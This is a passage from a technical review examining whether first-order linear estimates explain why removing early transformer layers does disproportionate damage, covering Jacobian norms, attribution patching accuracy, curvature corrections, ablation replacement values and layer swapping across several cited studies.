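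Removing a layer changes the stream at every token, so the missing routes matter a great deal here. A change at an earlier token could add to the change at the last token or cancel it. The MLP's Jacobian also changes, because the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it, and attention adds something different when the token is alone. The concentration the study found may well hold in full passages, but we can't use its figures to determine how much the change from a real removal grows or shrinks.

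A 2025 study of Llama 3.2 3B by Golden, cited by Fernando and Guitchounts, provides some support from another method. Golden held each nonlinear step at the value it took during the run, which made the model exactly linear. A related measure of rank fell to between 1 and 3. Freezing those steps leaves out how they would respond to a change, so this method also does not measure the effect of a removal.

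*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) includes the routes between tokens by estimating the spectral norm of each attention part's Jacobian over a whole sequence in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This norm was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. The routes missing from a one-token calculation can therefore be strong, at least for changes in the direction amplified most.

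### The greatest stretch of each layer

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) estimated the spectral norm of each layer's Jacobian, excluding the skip connection, in two 24-layer models. He started with a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it towards the one the layer stretches most, using ten prompts per layer.

| Layer | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.71 | 14.95 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.69 |
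| 5 | 1.45 | 5.10 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 4.51 |
| 23 | 2.18 | 12.31 |

In GPT-2 Medium, the norm falls from about 18 at layer 0 to 0.75 at layer 20 and rises again at the end. In Pythia, it follows a rough U shape with extra peaks at layers 3 and 5. The two models encode token positions differently, so Garcia trained small models that differed only in that encoding. Their norms followed similar profiles, which suggests that the encoding isn't responsible for the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia.

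A layer's norm alone doesn't determine whether a missing contribution grows or decays, because the skip connection adds the original change to whatever the layer does with it. With a norm of 0.75, a layer can multiply a change by anything from 0.25 to 1.75, so a norm below 1 guarantees only that the layer can't cancel the change completely. Garcia suggests that a missing contribution decays in GPT-2, where the norms of many later layers are below 1, and grows in Pythia, but this conclusion is firmer than the norms support.

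Each layer can multiply the size of a contribution by at most 1 plus the layer's norm. Multiplying these factors over layers 1 to 23 of GPT-2 Medium gives an upper limit of about 44 million on the growth of layer 0's contribution. Growth could reach that limit only if the change arrived at every layer in the direction that layer stretches most, and the layer's response pointed the same way as the change. Fernando and Guitchounts found that in Llama, the output directions of one layer's strongest effects overlap no more than chance with the directions the next layer stretches most. They note that Aubry and colleagues found alignment between layers in a study of more than 30 models, so this point is unsettled. The true growth is probably far below 44 million, and the norms give no useful lower limit.

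The norms are more informative about neighbouring layers. Layer 0's norm of 17.71 measures how sharply the layer responds to a change in the embedding, and has no effect on the layer's contribution once it enters the stream. Normalisation divides by the length of a layer's input, so a short embedding would produce a high norm like this.

Layer 0's contribution passes through layer 1, and then the same 22 layers process both it and layer 1's own contribution. Layer 1 has a norm of 1.82, so it can stretch layer 0's contribution by at most a factor of 2.82. Any larger difference between removing layer 0 and removing layer 1 must come from the sizes and directions of their contributions, or from effects that a small-change estimate misses.

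In GPT-2 Medium, removing layer 0 does far more damage than removing three later layers together. When Garcia removed layer 0, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 49% to zero. When he removed layers 1, 10 and 16, perplexity rose by only 13.1%. The two tests use different measures, but perplexity would rise far more than 13.1% in a model that could no longer predict words.

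Amplification in the late layers explains even less of the spike. In Pythia, the norms rise sharply after layer 12, but the contributions of layers 0 to 12 all pass through those late layers. Strong amplification there could make removing an early or middle layer hurt more than removing a late one, but it would not make removing layer 0 hurt more than removing layer 1 unless their contributions pointed in different directions.

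### Following a change through whole layers

Jaca and colleagues also measured growth directly by making a very small change to one token's embedding and following it through complete layers, including attention, MLP, normalisation and skip connections. The change grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) gave the same qualitative result.

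The MLPs, taken alone, behaved quite differently. Their average stretching rose towards the final layers, exactly where the whole change shrank. Part of the reason is that the MLP figures leave out the normalisation before each MLP, which weakens the layer's response when the stream is long. But weak layers would only leave the change as it was. If δ is the change and J the layer's Jacobian, the squared length after the layer is

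|δ|² + |Jδ|² + 2 δ · Jδ.

The first term comes from the skip connection and the second can't be negative, so the change shrinks only if the last term is negative enough to outweigh the second. For that, the layer's response must point against the change. The last layers damp the change in this way, even though their MLPs can strongly stretch other changes.

Growth in the first few layers is consistent with the idea that early contributions have more effect because of their position. But the change started in the embedding, so some of its growth happened in layer 0, and layer 0's own contribution doesn't undergo that growth. The changes were also tiny, starting at a few ten-thousandths at most. In the middle of the network, the size of the change was almost exactly proportional to its starting size, which confirms that the linear description works for changes this small. The experiment didn't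 test whether that description still works when a whole contribution is removed.

### A vision transformer

Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, measured growth at every depth in DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer. The model cuts an image into patches, treats each as a token and computes its answer from an extra class token. They wanted to know why merging or dropping patch tokens to save computation causes more errors when it is done early in the network.

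Their lemma applies the downstream product to a disturbance. To first order, the disturbance grows by at most a factor of the product's spectral norm, and it reaches that limit only along the direction the product stretches most. The growth of a random disturbance instead measures the average over directions.

They changed every patch token after a given layer by 10% of its length in a random direction, leaving the class token alone. They then measured the relative change in the final class token and divided it by 0.1. A result of 1 means that a 10% change in the patches produced a 10% change in the class token.

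| Images | Layers 1–4 | Layers 9–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| With noise | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Blurred | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| With fog | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Compressed | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Cha and colleagues call this quantity amplification, but every average is below 1, so the disturbance at the output was on average smaller, relative to the vectors involved, than the one they introduced. Early disturbances still had a larger effect than later ones, by a factor of 2.4 on clean images and 4.6 on noisy ones.

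Part of that decline follows from the set-up. Patches affect the answer only when the class token attends to them in later layers. No layers follow the last one, so the score there is zero by construction, and a disturbance a few layers earlier can reach the class token only in the few layers that remain. The decline therefore reflects both how much a disturbance grows from layer to layer and how many layers remain for it to reach the class token. In a language model, by contrast, every token's final vector produces a prediction, so a change made by the last layer affects the output directly.

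In the same experiment, the effect of depth also depended on the kind of disturbance. When Cha and colleagues removed 16 tokens at a single layer on noisy images, the output changed 11 to 38 times as much for the first four layers as for the last four, depending on the method. For random disturbances, the ratio was only 4.6. Reducing tokens early must therefore do more than disturb the stream in a random direction. It may, for example, destroy information that later layers still need.

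### The overlap nobody has measured

All these measurements describe how later layers affect either the worst-case change or random changes. A layer's contribution is neither of these. Training shaped it together with the layers that use it, so it could overlap strongly with the directions they amplify, or it could avoid them.

The number of later layers therefore doesn't determine the effect of removing a layer, even approximately. If a few directions grow 200-fold and the rest barely change, a modest difference in direction between two contributions can matter more than a difference of 30 layers in depth.

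To find out what happens to real contributions, an experimenter would need to measure, for each layer, how much v_l overlaps with the input directions that the downstream product stretches most, and how much the result, P_l v_l, overlaps with the direction that lowers the loss. None of these studies reports either overlap, although Fernando and Guitchounts already have the stretched directions for the single-token case.

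Automatic differentiation can carry the vector v_l forward through the later layers to give P_l v_l without computing the full matrices. This takes about as long as an ordinary run and includes every token of a real passage. Dividing the length of P_l v_l by the length of v_l gives the contribution's growth. Repeating the calculation with random vectors of the same length would show whether the contribution grows more than a random vector does. One backward pass gives the gradient g.

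If propagation causes the spike at layer 0, layer 0's contribution should grow much more than layer 1's, or end up much more closely aligned with the useful direction. If both contributions grow by similar factors and layer 0's is much longer, that would support the second explanation. If layer 0 doesn't stand out in growth, direction or length, the damage must come from how the later layers respond to a large change, which no Jacobian of the intact network can measure.

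## How well linear estimates match actual removals

The first-order estimate uses only the gradient of the intact network, but removing a layer takes away its whole contribution. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient barely changes as that contribution shrinks to zero. Tests have found that the gradient often changes a great deal even when the part removed is much smaller than a layer, such as an attention head or a neuron.

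### The exact cost of a removal

Suppose an experimenter multiplies layer l's contribution by a number s and lets the later layers respond. The intact network has s = 1, and removal sets s = 0. Let g_l(s) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after layer l at a given s. Then

removal cost of layer l = −∫ g_l(s) · v_l ds, taken from s = 0 to s = 1.

This is exact for any smooth network. The first-order estimate, −g_l(1) · v_l, replaces the average gradient over the range with the gradient at one end.

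If the gradient changes at a constant rate as layer l's contribution v_l is removed, the loss rises by ½ v_l · (H v_l) more than the estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the stream after layer l. Because v_l appears twice in this term, doubling it quadruples the error but only doubles the estimate.

The three-layer network from the start of the report, whose correct answer is 5, shows how much the correction can matter. The fourth column uses a different shortcut, the gradient measured with the contribution halved.

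| Layer removed | First-order estimate | With the second-order term | Gradient at half the contribution | Actual removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 23 | 20.1 | 19.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For layers 2 and 3, the loss is a quadratic function of s, so both corrections are exact. For layer 1, the second-order term overshoots because layer 2 squares its input, which makes the curvature change as s changes.

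If the correct answer is 4, all three first-order estimates are zero, as shown earlier. The second-order terms are 16, 4 and 1, and the actual increases in loss are 12.25, 4 and 1, so curvature accounts for nearly all of how the increase varies with depth.

### A gradient that has levelled off

The second-order term can fail too. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and one layer supplies the correct token's entire lead of 10 logits. The table shows the loss as that layer's contribution shrinks. The last column gives the increase in loss from removing the whole layer, as estimated from the gradient at each point.

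| Share of contribution kept | Probability of the correct token | Loss | Predicted removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 |

Removing the layer actually raises the loss by 0.69, about 1,500 times the estimate from the intact network. The intact model is so confident that slightly reducing its lead barely changes the loss, which rises quickly only once most of the layer's contribution is gone. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to only 0.003, because the curvature at the starting point is also tiny.

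In this example, the first-order estimate for the last layer can never be too high if the final normalisation stays fixed. The loss curves upwards as a function of the logits, so a tangent drawn at the intact network's logits never rises above it. The estimate can be too high for earlier layers, for example when a backup component responds only to a large change.

### Why the first layer is the hardest case

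The theorem of Abbes and colleagues relies on the first-order formula and assumes that the first layer's contribution is k times as large as each of the others. If k = 10 and the curvature is the same everywhere, the second-order error would be 100 times as large for the first layer as for any other layer, and ten times as large relative to the estimate. The linear estimate would therefore be least reliable at the first layer, where the theory depends on it most.

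Normalisation also makes the linear estimate less accurate when the embedding is short. Suppose the embedding is (0, 1) and layer 0 adds (3, 0), so that layer 1 receives (3, 1), or (0.95, 0.32) when scaled to length 1. Without layer 0, layer 1 receives (0, 1). The linear estimate instead predicts (0.85, 0.60), a change about a quarter of the true size. It predicts a small change in direction because the intact stream is long, but removing layer 0 also removes most of that length.

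### The same approximation for swapped activations

Most tests of linear estimates come from interpretability research. A common experiment there, called activation patching, replaces a component's output in one run with its output on a different prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effect of this swap by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two outputs. If the replacement is zero, the difference is minus the original output, and the formula gives the first-order estimate of removing the component.

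In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and actual effects for connections between components in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the actual effects (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, so Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

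Scatter alone flattens a fitted line, so the slope doesn't establish that the estimates are generally too high. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. If the estimated and actual effects had the same spread, an ordinary fit would also have a slope of 0.52, which is almost exactly the reported slope. The overestimate is clearer for connections with unusually high estimates. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed the value of one such connection from the original to the replacement, the score rose quickly and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting gradient gave too large an effect.

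Weak estimates can still help find important components. Overall, attribution patching recovered known circuits better than an older method that measured actual effects, and it used far less computation. Estimates can pick out the most important connections without getting the sizes of their effects right, but those sizes must be accurate to explain why the first layer accounts for 60% of the damage.

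Syed and colleagues also point out that the method fails completely when experimenters score an altered model by its KL divergence from the intact model, which measures how far its predictions have moved. The divergence is zero for the intact model and can't go lower, so its gradient there is zero and so is every estimate.

Results from swapping activations may not carry over to removals. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* points out that swapping measures the difference between a component's outputs on two inputs, while removal measures its full output on one. If a component adds 5 on one prompt and 4 on another, swapping the first value into the second run changes the stream by 1, but removing the component from that run changes it by 4. With equal curvature, the second-order error is 16 times as large for the removal.

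### Taking out the normalisation

Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the errors. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They gradually replaced each normalisation step in GPT-2 models with division by a constant, while training the models further to let them adapt. Loss on a filtered text collection rose by only 0.03 to 0.10.

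In the original GPT-2 Small, a linear estimate of each attention head's direct effect was off by an average of 49% of the true effect. The change left nothing nonlinear on the direct path from a head's output to the logits, so the error fell to zero.

Baroni and colleagues tested attribution patching by replacing the residual stream before each layer on 480 prompts from the indirect-object task. Its estimates were about as inaccurate in a model without normalisation as in one that had the same extra training but kept normalisation. Attention and the MLPs must therefore cause much of the error, at least for swaps between similar prompts. Normalisation could still matter more for removals, because deleting a large contribution changes the length of the stream more than such swaps do.

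### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the second-order term directly. For single neurons, they compared the curvature of the neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how the later layers respond.

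The Hessian for a stream of 4,096 numbers has almost 17 million entries, but the correction needs only the product of the Hessian and one vector, which automatic differentiation can compute with one extra backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the change into K equal steps and correct each step separately, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K². In the confident model example, five steps raise the estimate from 0.003 to 0.53, compared with the actual 0.69.

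The method was tested mainly on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | First-order | One second-order correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
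| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, where the changes were too large for the second-order formula. This is the same kind of overshoot as for layer 1 in the three-layer network. (The paper's text says that one correction reduces the error for heads by 72% to 90%, but across its main comparison the reductions range from about 4% to 92%, apart from the Pythia case.)

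The error on the factual task is harder to explain. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the path left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, although the exact integral has no error. Either the gradient changes too sharply for ten points to capture, or the estimate and the measured effect differ for another reason, such as numerical precision.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the three-layer network, the scores are 1.9, 1 and 0.5 from the first layer to the last, so the estimate is less reliable closer to the input. In Pythia-410M, however, the scores on the indirect-object task were highest in layers 11 to 15 of 24, which contain the heads that do the task. So a larger number of later layers doesn't by itself make an estimate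 less reliable.

Some of the tests set outputs to zero, as a removal does. Zhang and Wang report that their correction reduced the error by roughly 78% to 90% in three models, both for zeros and for other replacement values. These results cover heads and neurons, but deleting a whole layer is a larger change and may be more like the Pythia case.

### Two robot models

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) compared estimated and actual effects layer by layer in two robot-control models. They altered the written instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and then restored the original attention output in one layer at a time. They measured the error in the predicted movement.

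The accuracy of linear estimates can vary widely between residual networks. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the altered word was a direction, the estimates for several layers of π0.5 were close to zero or slightly positive, while the actual effects were clearly negative and at least dozens of times larger in magnitude.

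It is unclear from the study how the accuracy of the linear estimates depends on depth. One passage reports the largest gaps in the early layers of π0.5 and attributes them to the many nonlinear layers that follow. Another says that, apart from the changed directions, the estimates are reasonably good in the early layers and get worse later.

### Why single-layer costs do not add up

To first order, the effect of removing several layers together is the sum of the estimates for removing each one alone. If the measured effect differs from this sum, the difference must come from terms that the linear estimate leaves out. In the three-layer network, the two differ for every combination of layers.

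| Layers removed | Sum of the separate costs | Actual cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 27.25 | 24 |
| 1 and 3 | 22.25 | 13.06 |
| 2 and 3 | 11 | 8 |
| All three | 30.25 | 15 |

Removing layer 1 alone does more damage (19.25) than removing all three layers. Without layer 1, layer 3 receives such a small input that it subtracts from the residual stream, and removing layer 3 as well prevents that harm.

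Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derives an exact formula for the difference when an experimenter edits two layers. Let M(t_1, t_2) be the model's output score after removing a fraction t_1 of the earlier contribution and t_2 of the later one. The interaction is

M(1,1) − M(1,0) − M(0,1) + M(0,0) = ∫∫ ∂²M/∂t_1∂t_2 dt_1 dt_2,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The integrand is the rate at which removing more of the earlier layer changes the effect of removing the later one.

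Khemais applies the formula to a score that is linear in the final stream. The whole interaction then comes from the earlier layer's removal changing the later layer's input, and therefore its contribution. In the three-layer network, for example, layer 3 adds nothing once layer 2 is gone, so removing layer 3 as well has no further effect. The formula also holds for the loss, but the loss is curved, so two contributions can interact even if neither layer affects the other.

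To turn the formula into a numerical limit, Khemais needs to know how strongly the layers in between can respond, and attention is the difficult part. An attention head outputs a weighted average a of the value vectors v_j from different tokens. If p_j is the weight on an earlier token j, and u_j is that token's normalised input, the derivative is

∂a/∂u_j = p_j W_V + p_j (v_j − a)(W_Kᵀ q)ᵀ/√d.

Here W_V and W_K are the matrices that compute values and keys, q is the query of the token that is reading, and d is the length of the query. The first term describes the change in the information that token j supplies. The second describes the change in how much attention it attracts, which matters only if its value differs from the current average. The largest possible stretch is therefore at most

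p_j ‖W_V‖ + p_j |v_j − a| ‖W_K‖ |q|/√d,

where the double bars denote spectral norms.

Khemais checked this limit at 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and no measured response exceeded it. The limit was 12 to 111 times as large as the greatest response measured, with a median of 71. Part of that gap may exist because the test tried only 24 random directions at each place and so probably missed the one that produces the greatest response. A second version of the limit, which uses only the weights and the attention p_j, was typically 170,000 times too large.

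The formula for the interaction has been proved, but no useful limit on its size has been. The attention result covers changing one earlier token at a time and leaves out a token's effect on its own query, whereas removing a layer changes every token. Errors also compound when the limits for successive layers are multiplied. If each limit were 71 times too large, the product over ten layers would be about 3 × 10^18 times too large. Khemais describes the multi-layer limit as unverified and probably loose.

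Khemais also finds no simple rule for the sign of the interaction, so measuring the effect of removing each layer separately isn't enough to tell whether two layers are redundant or depend on each other. One rule, based on the sum of the two separate effects, predicted the sign correctly in two of three measured cases.

The paper also claims that when only an MLP is removed, at any depth, the result exactly matches a prediction that holds everything else fixed. Under the paper's own definitions, this is guaranteed only for the last layer's MLP, because removing an earlier one also changes what later layers compute. The formula for the interaction doesn't depend on this claim.

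### What takes the place of the contribution

Zero is a natural replacement for a layer's contribution in a residual network, but later layers may never receive that value in normal use. Suppose a layer adds 10 to a number in the stream on half of all inputs and 12 on the other half. Replacing the contribution with zero changes the stream by 10 or 12, while replacing it with its mean, 11, changes the stream by only 1. Both replacements erase the information about which kind of input it was, but the average squared change is 122 for zero and 1 for the mean, so the linear estimate is much more reliable for the mean.

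Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does harm. It deletes information about the input, and it can also disrupt later layers by giving them a value that fits a different input or no input at all. To reduce the second harm, they search for the single constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less, because choosing randomly among constants averages their damage, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

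Researchers compared ways of replacing the outputs of attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. For the median component, the least damaging constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as the component's output on a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as its average output. Most of the damage from zeroing a typical component therefore came from using zero as the replacement rather than from losing the component's information.

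The choice of replacement also changed the ranking of components. As a reference, Li and Janson ranked components using replacements taken from the same prompt with different names. The ranking from zeroing had a correlation of 0.590 with this reference, compared with 0.825 for the average and 0.907 for the best constant.

The choice of replacement value matters for the spike at the first layer. If layer 0 adds a large vector that hardly varies between inputs, setting it to zero could ruin the model even though a constant vector could replace it. Replacing each layer's output with its average or the best constant would show how much of the spike remains. Li and Janson's comparison doesn't show this because it covers only parts of layers on one narrow task.

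When a contribution is split into parts, one part's share of the effect can exceed 100%, even where the linear estimate is accurate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has an effect of 3 and the rest has an effect of −1, the whole has an effect of only 2. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction of the final state from another prompt moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state.

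### Deleting, copying and exchanging layers

Garcia's *No Free Swap* compares deleting a layer with two ways of putting another layer in its place. "Replacement" copies one layer's weights into another layer's position, so one function runs twice and the other is lost. "Interchange" swaps two layers, as Lad and colleagues did with neighbouring ones. Garcia measures the effect of each by the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

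In GPT-2 Medium, copying weights between layers 4 and 5 changed the predictions by only 0.036 in the worse of the two directions. The change was below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers and 2.60 for the other pair, layers 0 and 1. However, the paper also reports that every pair containing the last layer was above 2.0, which contradicts this count. The first layer is therefore exceptional in this model even when another layer's output replaces its own.

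Deleting a layer and replacing it can give very different results. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 7 raised perplexity by 9.6%, but copying weights between layers 6 and 7 in one of the two directions changed the predictions so much that the divergence wasn't finite. Even when deleting a layer does little harm, its weights may not work in a neighboring layer's place, or the neighbor's weights may not work in its place.

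Which layers appear safe to delete depends on the test, so a low score on one test does not replace measuring the effect of the removal. Deleting layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, which Garcia chose by interchange, raised perplexity by 2.5%. Deleting three layers chosen this way raised it by 10.2%, compared with 24.3% for three layers chosen by the similarity of their internal vectors. Choosing by replacement led to several times as much damage as choosing by interchange in this model, but the two methods did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B.

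### A layer-by-layer test of the formula

The formula of Abbes and colleagues makes a separate prediction for every layer, so an experimenter can check it against the measured profile. The experimenter computes −g_l · v_l for each layer, including every token, and averages it over many texts, then removes each layer in turn and measures the rise in loss on the same texts. The estimate is useful as a test of the explanation rather than as a way to save computing time, since measuring the removals directly in a 36-layer model takes only 36 additional runs per text.

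The comparison should include the sizes of the estimated and measured effects of removing each layer, and it should be repeated without layer 0. Layer 0 alone could push the ordinary correlation close to 1 even if the estimates for all the other layers were random, and it can raise the cosine similarities between tasks in the same way. A rank correlation ignores size, so it could be high even if the estimate for layer 0 were a hundred times too small.

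The experimenter should also reduce each layer's contribution in steps, from full size to zero, and record the loss at each step. If the loss for layer 0 rises linearly at the rate given by the intact gradient, the downstream product describes the removal well. If the loss stays nearly flat and then rises steeply when little of the contribution is left, the intact network's Jacobians can't explain the spike. Reducing the contribution to its average instead of zero would show whether the steep rise comes from losing information or from giving the later layers an input they weren't trained on.
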